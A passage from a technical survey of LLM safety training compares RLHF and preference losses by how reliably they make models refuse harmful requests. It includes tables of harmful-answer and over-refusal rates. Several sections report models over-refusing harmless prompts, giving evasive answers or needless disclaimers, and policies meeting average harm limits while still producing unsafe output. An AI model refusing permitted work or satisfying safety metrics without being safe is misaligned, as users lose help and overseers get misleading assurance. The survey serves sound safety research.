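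The PPO runs converged within 20,000 steps at every setting without a floor on penalties. But the reward model's range probably kept the penalties moderate, and Wang and colleagues did not test the same ceiling with a floor added.

### The Inada Reward Transformation

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow a curve from economics. The Inada conditions describe a good that is worth a great deal to someone who has almost none of it and very little to someone who has plenty. Their Inada Reward Transformation sets a threshold τ for an acceptable score. In the version that worked best,

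IRT(r) = ln( r − τ + 1 ) if r > τ, and b · (r − τ) otherwise

with τ = 0 and b = 2. A score of 10 becomes 2.4 and a score of −10 becomes −20. This logarithm slows gains without capping them, though other settings of the curve do have a ceiling.

A developer can apply the transformation to helpfulness, to discount surplus helpfulness, or to harmlessness, to enlarge the penalty for harm. Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed only the harmlessness score in their main experiments. They trained Gemma 2B on the Anthropic data and had a larger Gemma model compare its answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum of the two scores. The win rates leave out ties:

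| Change to the harmlessness score | Harmlessness wins | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness wins | Helpfulness ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller gains and doubled penalties | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| Smaller gains only | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| Doubled penalties only | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

With smaller gains alone, the model often evaded questions, which explains the collapse in helpfulness. This is surprising, because doubling the penalty for harm should normally encourage evasion, not prevent it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues report some sensitivity to the settings, so these rows are weak evidence about the effect of each half of the curve. The comparison model was also a poor baseline. For example, it added a disclaimer that it was not a doctor when a user asked about hot dog toppings.

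Still, doubling the penalties without any flattening beat the plain sum on both measures, so this small model could be trained with a steeper, unbounded penalty even with no limit on gains.

### Safe RLHF and a price for harm

Both transformations still trade helpfulness against harm within one total. Constrained training instead maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to RLHF. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness and labelled each one safe or unsafe. A reward model learned the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learned to give harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.

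Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee this, so they limited the average cost instead:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ πref), subject to E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ limit

Training replaces the reward r with r − λ·c, where c is the cost, and adjusts the multiplier λ as it goes. λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes λ as a learned penalty for breaking the constraint.

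Three rounds of this training, with new adversarial prompts from the second round on, cut the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful from 53.08% in Alpaca-7B to 2.45%. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed values of λ between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low values improved one quality at the expense of the other, and moderate values still did worse than letting λ change during training. Safe RLHF made the model much safer, but a harmful rate of 2.45% corresponds to only 3.7 nats, which is far from one failure in a million.

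### How a multiplier outweighs a capped reward

The weak result does not come from the form of the objective. Suppose a policy either refuses or complies and starts with even odds. Refusing has a reward and cost of 0. Complying has a cost of 1 and a reward of 1, the most that the capped helpfulness score allows. At the optimum with β = 0.1, the log-odds of refusing are (λ − 1)/0.1:

| Multiplier λ | Log-odds of refusing | Compliance |
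|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 nats | 99.995% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.46 | 4.6 nats | 1% |
| 2.38 | 13.8 nats | 1 in a million |

At this β, a reward range of 1 sets a 10-nat cap. The cap does not apply to the penalty, so a moderate multiplier is enough for near-absolute refusal.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, prove a general version. Let R be the range of the reward and δ the smallest probability with which the reference policy gives a safe response to any prompt. Unsafe responses then have a total probability of at most ε if each one carries a penalty of

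R + β · log( (1 − δ)/δ ) + β · log( (1 − ε)/ε )

With R = 1, β = 0.1 and a reference policy that complies 90% of the time, a penalty of 2.6 reduces compliance to one in a million.

Several newer methods limit the multiplier itself. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps it between zero and a fixed maximum, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty. In the two-response example, a maximum of 3 would allow near-absolute refusal, while a maximum of 2 would leave the probability of compliance at one in 22,000.

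### Why a limit on average harm is too weak

Safe RLHF's multiplier stops rising once the average cost meets the limit. With a limit of 0.01, the multiplier in the example stops at 1.46, where the policy still complies 1% of the time. A developer could set the limit at one in a million, but then almost every batch of 1,000 responses would contain no harmful responses. The multiplier would drift down until a rare failure pushed it up again.

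Averaging harm scores over prompts permits worse failures. If one prompt in 200 is dangerous, complying with it scores 1, and all other answers score 0, a policy that always complies has an average score of 0.005. That meets a limit of 0.01, so the policy incurs no penalty. Scoring severe harm at 100 would help, but the same limit would still allow one such answer in every 10,000.

Negative costs weaken the limit further, because very safe responses can offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the policy counts as safe although half its responses are harmful. Their method, RePO, prevents this offsetting by counting every negative cost as zero when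 it sets the penalty.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Responses with a positive cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 9.4% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.9 | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | −12.4 | 8.5% |

Both Safe RLHF models easily met the average limit but still produced many unsafe responses. RePO produced fewer without losing helpfulness, but this evaluation used the same cost model as training. On a mostly different set of prompts, GPT-4 judged 72% and 69% of RePO's responses safe, compared with 51% and 46% for Safe RLHF.

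RePO's multiplier never falls, but its training code divides the combined objective for unsafe responses by 1 + λ, so as λ grows, the effective score of an unsafe response approaches −c and goes no lower. In the two-response example, this would cap the preference for refusing at 10 nats. The cap would rise to 50 nats for a harmful answer with a cost of 5.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares whole distributions of costs. Its method, RAD, sorts the costs of the new policy and the reference policy from lowest to highest and rewards the new policy for having a lower cost at each point. RAD produced less harmful responses than Safe RLHF, including on a benchmark unlike its training data, and stayed competitive in helpfulness. However, its constraint adds up the improvements and leaves out the points where costs rose. Large improvements in ordinary answers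 could therefore satisfy it even if the worst answers got no better, unless the developer gives the worst ones most of the weight.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on conditional value at risk, the average over the worst fraction α of responses. With α at 1%, a harmful answer counts a hundred times as much as in an ordinary average. A limit of 0.01 on this measure would allow harm in one response in 10,000, while the same limit on the ordinary average would allow it in one in 100.

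Safe RLHF also gives no formal assurance that the finished model meets its limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses this by adding a statistical guarantee. Such a guarantee would take a lot of testing for the strongest refusals, because ruling out a failure rate above one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million responses without a failure.

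### SafeDPO's hard constraint

Kim and colleagues return to the original requirement that every response be safe. They give each unsafe response a reward of minus infinity, so its probability under the best policy is zero. Azar and colleagues criticised this same extreme optimum in DPO, but here the developer chooses it deliberately and only for responses labelled unsafe.

In practice, SafeDPO changes the preference data. If raters preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, it swaps the two. If both responses are unsafe, it discards the pair. Training then uses DPO's loss with a margin Δ for pairs that contain one safe and one unsafe response:

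−log σ( βh − Δ )

*BSO* (2026) describes the margin as a heuristic. The margin does not change the best policy, because that policy already gives unsafe responses no probability, but it keeps the push strong for longer. With β = 0.1 and Δ = 10, the push has half its maximum strength at a shift of 100 nats, where it would have almost vanished without the margin.

Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 pairs and generated one answer to each test prompt. A cost model rated about 97% of the answers safe, and GPT-4 rated all of them safe. Safety was high with no margin and changed little for margins up to 20, but a margin of 50 reduced helpfulness. Removing pairs whose preferred answer was unsafe, without swapping any, was much less effective.

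SafeDPO keeps pairs of two safe responses, which can include pairs of two refusals. Razin and colleagues found that training on such refusal pairs can move probability to harmful answers. SafeDPO's guarantee describes the best policy, which a real network may not reach.

### What an open downside costs

A strong penalty makes errors in the harm score more serious. If the cost model in the two-response example wrongly gives a harmless answer a cost of 1, the policy at λ = 2.38 would refuse that request almost every time. If the cost model wrongly gives a harmful answer a cost of 0, the policy complies 99.995% of the time, and no value of λ can correct this.

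Such errors are common. Dai and colleagues' cost models classified 95.6%, 84.5% and 85.9% of test responses correctly in the three rounds. Judges also disagree about finished models. GPT-4 gave SafeDPO a perfect safety rating on the full test set, but human annotators gave it 0.943 on 100 test prompts, close to Safe RLHF's 0.932.

The SafeDPO model fully or partly refused 12.4% of the harmless but dangerous-looking prompts in XSTest, compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues attribute this higher rate of over-refusal to SafeDPO's hard constraint, since Safe RLHF's average limit tolerates some risk in borderline cases. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and sets the balance between reward and safety penalty as the model generates text, which could make such trade-offs easier to adjust.

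The evidence on instability is more theoretical. The policy breaks the limit if λ reacts too slowly and becomes overcautious if λ reacts too strongly. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate instability with a simple problem in which one variable is updated to increase the product of the two and the other to decrease it. Ordinary updates circle the solution and move further from it with each step. With an effective step size of 0.1, the distance doubles about every 140 steps. The average of all the steps can still approach the solution, but developers deploy the final model rather than the average.

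The KL penalty makes real training better behaved than this example, but it doesn't restore the guarantee for the last version. Li, Ju and Shroff propose updates that anticipate the next step, and prove that these converge for an idealised policy and come close for a real network. Their proof assumes every score, including the harm score, lies within fixed bounds. A developer can accept that assumption and still get strong refusals, because the multiplier can enlarge a bounded harm score.

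Unbounded penalties could also disrupt the critic, as rare large rewards did in van Hasselt and colleagues' experiments. RePO trains a separate critic for costs, which keeps large penalties out of the helpfulness estimates. The experiments with one-sided rewards compared the models' answers and did not isolate the critic's errors, so the size of any disruption is unknown.

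## Refusal rates measured under different objectives

If bounded objectives ruled out near-absolute refusal, models trained with them should comply with dangerous requests more often than models trained without a bound. Several groups have trained copies of one model with different losses and counted the harmful answers. These tests can detect large differences between losses, but they are too small to show whether a model's refusal is near-absolute.

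### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no harmful answers is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A test with no harmful answers therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that p is below 3/n.

| Responses without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Log-odds of refusing at that limit |
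|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 4.4 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 5.8 nats |
| 14,000 | 0.02% | 8.4 nats |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 13.8 nats |

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. Most of the tests below use between a few hundred and 14,000 harmful prompts, so even a perfect score would leave more than 5 nats unproven.

The limit also applies only to the average over prompts. Suppose a test asks 1,000 questions once each, and the model has a 50% chance of complying with one of them and never complies with the others. The average failure rate is 0.05%, and half of such tests will record no failures. Requests disguised to get past a model's training usually succeed more often than plain ones, so tests that use only plain requests tend to make refusals look more reliable than they are.

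Automatic judges add errors of their own. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) checked its judge model against human annotators, who agreed with it on 98.4% of safety judgements, but the remaining 1.6% is larger than many of the differences between methods below.

### Eleven losses on one safety dataset

Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, in *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*. They started from Falcon 11B Instruct, an open model, and trained a separate copy with each of eleven losses. All the copies were trained on the same 47,077 preference pairs, in which the chosen response was the safer one. They then gave every model about 14,000 harmful prompts from the ALERT benchmark and used a classifier to label each answer safe or unsafe. They also used IFEval to measure how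 well the models followed precise instructions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Loss | How it limits the preference gap | Safe answers | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 64.42% | 0.387 |
| ORPO | Fading pull | 66.35% | – |
| SPPO | Finite target | 95.13% | 0.380 |
| NCA | Fading pull | 97.97% | 0.371 |
| KTO | Fading pull | 98.67% | 0.363 |
| DPO | Fading pull | 99.30% | 0.373 |
| SLiC | Finite target | 99.84% | 0.360 |
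| Robust DPO | Pull that never fades out | 99.86% | 0.387 |
| IPO | Finite target | 99.87% | 0.274 |

The three losses left out of the table scored between 99.81% and 99.83%.

IPO left about 18 unsafe answers and DPO about 98. If a finite target weakened refusals, DPO should have done better than both IPO and SLiC. But finite targets do not explain the ranking either. SPPO, which also has a finite target because it pulls the log-probability of each response towards a fixed value, came second to last.

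Robust DPO allows for wrong labels by subtracting a term for the reversed label, whereas label smoothing adds one. As a result, robust DPO never stops widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers. With an assumed error rate of 10%, its push to widen the gap always keeps at least 20% of its initial strength. Even so, the number of refusals differed by about one answer between robust DPO and a loss that narrows gaps larger than its target.

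These figures also allow a rough check of IPO's cap. At β = 0.1, the target is a shift of 5 nats. Falcon gave unsafe answers 35.6% of the time before training, and a 5-nat shift on every prompt would leave at least 0.37%, or 52 unsafe answers in 14,000. After training, it gave about a third that many. If the answers were ordinary samples, either β was below 0.1 or training pushed the policy past its target, as happened with the squared loss in the summarisation experiment.

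Using the same starting model and data separates the effect of the loss from the effect of the data. It doesn't isolate the effect of the bound, because the losses also differ in how strongly they update the model at the start of training and in how they treat pairs that the model ranks badly wrong. Changing β from 0.1 to 0.01 moves IPO's target from 5 nats to 50, so a single score for each loss provides little evidence about the effect of its target.

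IPO's safety came with the largest fall in instruction-following, from 0.387 to 0.274. Robust DPO was just as safe and its score on that test did not fall, so reliable refusal does not require this loss. Alami and colleagues recommend NCA as the best balance between safety and general ability, although it left about 280 unsafe answers. They also report a loss of mathematical ability, but Falcon solved only 1.2% of the mathematics problems before training, so its score could not fall far. ALERT does not measure over-refusal, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

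### How much depends on the data

Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) also measured over-refusal in *Safe at the Margins*. They trained SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 for Southeast Asian languages, to respond safely to toxic prompts in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. They had both a refusal and the model's original unsafe answer for each unsafe prompt, but only a good answer for each safe prompt. DPO needs pairs of answers, so it could use only the unsafe prompts, while KTO could use both kinds.

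Some runs began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. The test had 12,500 unsafe and 12,500 safe prompts.

| Training | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 0.2% | 50.5% |
| SFT | 98.5% | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| DPO | 92.7% | 69.4% | 7.4% |
| KTO | 76.5% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 99.4% | 24.0% | 8.1% |
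| SFT, then KTO | 99.6% | 1.0% | 8.7% |
| SFT, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 99.3% | 30.6% | 8.4% |

The over-refusal came mainly from the lack of safe prompts in training. After SFT, KTO refused only 1.0% of safe prompts, far fewer than DPO. When Lim and colleagues trained KTO on only the unsafe prompts, it refused 30.6% of the safe ones, more than DPO did. This is the best-controlled comparison of training data among these studies, but it does not isolate the effect of the bound, since DPO and KTO differ in more than how their gradients shrink.

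The last column shows that a measuring tool can limit how low a measured failure rate can go. After SFT and KTO, the model refused 99.6% of unsafe prompts, yet 8.7% of its answers counted as toxic, so at least 8.3% must have counted as both. This may be because some refusals repeated offensive words from the prompt. With that much overlap, toxicity scores cannot distinguish a remaining failure rate of one in 100 from one in a million.

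KTO without SFT refused only 76.5% of unsafe prompts, possibly because its objective is bounded. During training, the KL divergence from the reference policy rose suddenly and the model's scores on unsafe examples got worse. Lim and colleagues suspect that KTO's value function flattens in the wrong places. Suppose two responses have both become 10 nats more likely, one when the KL divergence is 5 and the other when it is 10. With β = 1, KTO gives the second response's gradient about 38 times as much weight, although the policy has drifted further. Their corrected version trained more smoothly but refused no more often (75.2%). Starting with SFT solved the problem, so KTO's loss does not itself limit refusals to that rate.

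Adding DPO reduced over-refusal in Hausa. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that a model trained by SFT refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. DPO cut this to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful test prompt. The paper attributes the improvement to DPO widening the gap between a preferred refusal and a rejected harmful answer. This explanation is incomplete, because training on the same kind of pair increased over-refusal in Singlish.

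Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs of refusals can weaken refusals, and training on general preference data can do the same. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that DPO on Chatbot Arena votes lowered one model's refusal rate on harmful prompts by 9.1 percentage points. All these cases used the same loss function.

NPO, which trains only on harmful answers, has produced mixed results. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes choosing it as a baseline because of strong results elsewhere, then dropping it after extensive tuning failed to make it work well. NPO's training signal weakens as DPO's does, but NPO also gives the model no example of what to write instead, so this failure is weak evidence about the effect of the weakening signal.

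### One loss at both ends of the ranking

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) is an example of how poorly a loss's name predicts its effect on safety. It combines ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen response with a saturating preference term, and it uses no reference policy. In the Falcon experiment, it barely improved safety. Janiak and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO, starting each run from the same SFT checkpoint. PPO and DPO produced the safest models, and ORPO produced the least safe.

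PPO ranked near the top, which is evidence against the idea that its clipping weakens refusals. But the comparison does not isolate clipping, because the PPO model was trained on a reward model's scores of its own responses, while the DPO model was trained on fixed pairs. The safety score also combined harmful compliance, over-refusal and a broader rating of harmlessness, so it does not measure refusals alone.

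In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) got a very different result with ORPO. They trained three base models with ORPO, SFT and a form of SFT whose examples explain why a request is safe or harmful. Each cell in the table gives the share of 420 harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer, then the share of 250 harmless but dangerous-looking prompts that the model refused.

| Base model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
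|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.3% / 59.6% | 6.7% / 42.8% | 1.2% / 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 0.0% / 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.4% / 62.4% | 4.3% / 24.0% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

Every model gave the fewest harmful answers when trained with ORPO. But ORPO needs preference pairs, so Nguyen and colleagues used a different set of 11,179 prompts for it. The SFT runs used 4,000 prompts from a safety dataset and 16,000 harmless ones. These differences in the data could largely explain why ORPO produced fewer harmful answers, and perhaps explain some of its poor results elsewhere.

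Gemma's perfect score is also less certain than the paper's 95% confidence interval of 0.0% to 0.0% implies. The paper calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the results, but resampling 420 successes can only produce successes. By the 3/n rule, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.7%.

Differences are even harder to interpret in *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which compared SFT with GRPO, a method that clips probability ratios and standardises rewards. After SFT, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave harmful answers to 0.64% of the questions in StrongREJECT and none of those in AdvBench. After GRPO, it gave harmful answers to none of the questions in StrongREJECT and 0.38% of those in AdvBench. These benchmarks have 313 and 520 questions, so each method failed about twice in total.

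The two methods also answered almost the same share of harmless prompts, 81.6% with SFT and 82.0% with GRPO, down from 94.4% before training. PolicyAlign, which trains a model to behave as it would with a written safety policy in its prompt, had no failures on either harmful set and answered 88.8% of the harmless prompts. Its better balance may come from the training signal, which was another model's example answers for SFT, a reward model for GRPO and the policy text for PolicyAlign.

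Comparing losses at the same β does not isolate the effect of a bound. In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained models with DPO, IPO, robust DPO and other losses at β = 0.1 and one learning rate. IPO, unlike DPO, has a finite target, but the two losses also differ in curvature and in how strongly they push the model at the start of training. A cleaner experiment would use a single loss, such as a hinge, and vary only its target margin. SafeDPO's runs with different margins come closest to this. Safety changed little across those runs, but the margins were soft and did not cap the preference.

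Yang and colleagues studied a different cause of weak refusals. Their method, ShaPO, makes training robust to small worst-case changes to the neurons most closely linked to safety. It improved safety across several benchmarks, and combining it with methods for noisy labels improved safety further. How well refusals generalize to new prompts may therefore depend on where training leaves the network's weights as well as on the size of the preference gap.

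### When training stops finding failures

All these comparisons use finished models. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) instead tracked the probability of bad outputs during training. Standard reinforcement learning lowered it quickly at first and then made little further progress.

Their explanation is that the policy learns from its own samples. Training directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the policy produces it. Otherwise the probability falls only indirectly, when other responses become more likely or training penalises similar ones. As the policy improves, it produces fewer bad outputs and so receives fewer direct corrections.

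Suppose a policy complies with a dangerous request once in 10,000 times, and training draws 16 responses each time it visits that request. The chance that at least one response complies is

1 − 0.9999¹⁶ ≈ 0.0016

which is one visit in about 625. On the other visits all 16 responses are refusals, and if the reward model scores them alike, they contain no information about the difference between refusing and complying. At a compliance rate of one in a million, a failure appears in one visit in 62,500. The arithmetic that limits testing limits this kind of training as well.

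Preference losses that use fixed pairs partly avoid the problem, because a pair can include a harmful answer even if the policy is very unlikely to write it. But Zhao and colleagues point out that such training may not generalise to failures missing from the dataset.

### How RePULSe looks for bad outputs

Zhao and colleagues developed RePULSe, which trains a second language model to find outputs that score badly but that the policy might still produce. They call this second model the proposal. Ideally, it would generate each output with a probability proportional to

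π(y|x) · exp( −κ · r(x, y) )

where r is the reward and the constant κ controls how strongly low rewards are favoured. The factor π(y|x) keeps the search on outputs that are still relatively likely under the policy. As the policy changes, so does this target, and the proposal keeps learning to follow it.

Each training step applies standard reinforcement learning to ordinary samples from the policy to maintain the average reward. It also uses a second loss to lower the policy's log-probability of samples from the proposal, most of which are bad. Because the proposal is imperfect, each of its samples is weighted by its desired probability divided by its probability under the proposal. The weights are then scaled to add up to one.

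If half of the proposal's outputs were harmful, 16 samples would contain eight harmful answers on average, while the policy in the example would need about 5,000 visits to produce that many. The second loss also keeps its strength as failures become rare, because it averages only over the bad outputs, whereas the gradient of the average reward shrinks in proportion to the failure rate, even with perfect sampling.

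A coefficient sets the weight of the second loss, and values between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked best. Higher values reduced the average reward too much. Zhao and colleagues considered unlikelihood training, a gentler way to lower probabilities, but it scales the push on a token by p/(1 − p). A token with a probability of one in 10,000 would get only about a ten-thousandth of the push, which makes the method a poor choice for removing rare failures.

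Another experiment used ordinary reinforcement learning on the proposal's samples, comparing each sample with the average of the others. The policy learned to produce outputs that were bad but not the worst, because those scored above the average.

### The experiments with RePULSe

In the first experiment, DistilGPT2, a very small language model, had to complete the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, and an output counted as bad if it contained a token from a list of mostly swear words. Because the outputs were so short, Zhao and colleagues could add up the probabilities of the bad ones directly instead of counting rare samples.

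Two standard methods, PPO and REINFORCE (a simpler algorithm without clipping), soon stopped reducing the total probability of bad outputs, while RePULSe kept lowering it and ended at a much lower level. Average reward was nearly identical for all the methods, so a chart of it would not have shown the difference.

Clipping did not cause PPO to stall, because this version of PPO made only one pass over each batch, and clipping has no effect in that case. REINFORCE, which has no clipping, also stalled.

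The second set of experiments used two chat models, SmolLM with 135 million parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. Zhao and colleagues trained both on 20,000 prompts, some designed to draw out harmful answers. They counted an output as bad if its reward was below −5 for SmolLM or −7 for Llama. Because RePULSe needs samples from two models, they gave it half as many policy updates to keep the total number of samples equal. It still achieved a better trade-off between the average return, which is the reward minus the KL penalty, and the frequency of bad outputs. For SmolLM, the advantage appeared only where bad outputs were already rare.

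One baseline used an uncapped penalty, subtracting from the reward an extra amount that grew exponentially as the reward fell. With typical settings, a reward of −5 became about −9.5, while a reward of 5 became 4.8. This baseline did not match RePULSe at low failure rates. A larger penalty increases the effect of each failure on training, but the policy still has to produce a failure before the penalty can apply.

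Another baseline kept RePULSe's second loss but sampled the bad outputs from the policy itself. It also did worse than RePULSe, which suggests that the separate proposal matters, not just the second loss.

The measurements fall well short of establishing near-absolute refusal. The final test drew 50,000 samples from each trained SmolLM model and 10,000 from each trained Llama model. Even if no sample had failed, these tests could rule out only failure rates above 6 in 100,000 for SmolLM and 3 in 10,000 for Llama. Reward thresholds are also only a proxy for harm. The SmolLM answers ended after 20 tokens, so a response that began evasively could still have become harmful later.

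With weaker KL penalties, training took longer to converge, and RePULSe did worse than standard methods given twice as many policy updates. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to overtake them eventually, but lacked the computing power to check. A model that is already very safe may give the proposal too few bad outputs to learn from, which would bring back the original problem. With a capable model, the proposal would itself be a harmful system that someone could steal.

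### The floor set by the KL penalty

Zhao and colleagues argue that whenever the reference policy has some chance of producing bad outputs, a KL penalty creates a trade-off that better sampling does not remove. The policy with the highest return also has some chance of producing those outputs, so any policy that produces them less often must earn a lower return.

The formula for bounded rewards shows how high this floor can be. Llama's rewards were usually between −10 and 10, and the KL coefficient in that experiment was 2. The largest possible shift was therefore about 20/2 = 10 nats, which would lower a 50% failure rate to one in 22,000. SmolLM's rewards ranged from about −7 to 7 with a coefficient of 0.2, which allows a shift of up to 70 nats. Zhao and colleagues chose fairly high coefficients so that their runs could come close to convergence.

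This floor comes from the penalised objective, and a policy can go below it if training includes something else that lowers the probability of bad outputs, such as RePULSe's second loss. In a version of the two-token experiment with a KL coefficient of 10, RePULSe reached lower probabilities of bad outputs than the baseline with enlarged penalties, at a similar average return. A developer could also accept a lower return on dangerous requests or use a smaller KL coefficient for them.

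### Refusal figures for released models

Released models show similar limits. Wu and colleagues tested three open-weight models as their developers had released them, before any further safety training:

| Model | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 4.15% | 2.12% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2.24% | 0.58% | 94.4% |
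| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1.28% | 0.19% | 96.4% |

The lowest figure, 0.19%, is one harmful answer in 520. With one failure, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 0.9%, so this result supports an average preference for refusing of only 4.7 nats.

A newer open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, gave harmful answers to at most 6% of the prompts in each of three test sets. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls it "essentially refuse-everything", which is fair compared with the other models in the paper, but a 6% failure rate corresponds to only 2.8 nats.

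Knowing how a developer trained a model is of limited help in explaining its refusal rate. Meta used DPO for Llama 3, as Lim and colleagues note, so no finite preference strength minimized the preference loss when labels agreed. But Meta also used supervised fine-tuning, and we can't tell from a refusal rate measured after both stages how much each contributed.

The choice of test can affect the measured rate of unsafe answers more than the choice of loss. On ALERT, Alami and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 15.8% of prompts. Angell and colleagues measured 1.6% for what appears to be the same model, using different questions, a different judge and greedy decoding. The two results are about 2.4 nats apart, compared with 1.7 nats between DPO and IPO in the Falcon experiment.
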